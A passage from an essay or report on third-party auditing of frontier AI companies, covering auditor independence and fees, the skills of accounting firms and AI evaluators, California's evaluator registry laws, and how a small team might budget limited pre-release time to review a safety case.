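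Reviewers also need to be free to give bad news without losing their income. Brundage and colleagues say that payment should never depend on the result, but add that an auditor may still be lenient with a company to win repeat business. Other industries often become concerned about dependence when one client provides 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees. An AI auditor with five clients paying equal fees would get 20% from each, and there are few frontier developers. Brundage and colleagues therefore want researchers to find ways of paying auditors that don't make them directly dependent on the companies they audit.

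Few reviewers have all the necessary skills. Homewood and colleagues rate the big accounting firms highly for compliance work and handling secrets but poorly for knowledge of AI, while organisations such as METR know AI well but had no experience of compliance reviews. Pairing the two is sensible if one of them takes responsibility for the overall result.

California is starting to regulate reviewers. Johnson's (2026) *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* reports that the governor signed laws in September to set standards for independent verification organisations and create a registry of evaluators. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* adds that only registered evaluators will be able to carry out AI audits. In December, Washenko's (2026) *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major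 AI companies* described a further proposal, the Assure Act. Auditors inside a company could see problems earlier, but working with its staff every day might make them less willing to criticise.

The time before release is often the tightest limit on a review. Four reviewers with three weeks have 60 person-days, less than the four person-months that another team spent on one DeepMind safety case. They might spend ten person-days listing hazards themselves and checking the case for disqualifying omissions, ten reading the whole document and finding the claims its conclusion depends on, 30 examining the two or three most important of those claims, and ten on random checks and writing the report. If no hazard stands out, they should spread the 30 person-days over more claims.

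These proportions are only a guess, but the team can use its time better by starting early. Brundage and colleagues recommend reviewing slow-changing things such as governance once or twice a year, with further checks when there is a release or a serious incident. Reviewers who already know the company can then concentrate on what is new about the model. Homewood and colleagues add that if staff are more careful while reviewers are watching, reviewing around a release will make them more careful when it matters most. Companies will resist any review that could delay a launch, so they should agree with the reviewers on time and access before the reviewers have found anything.
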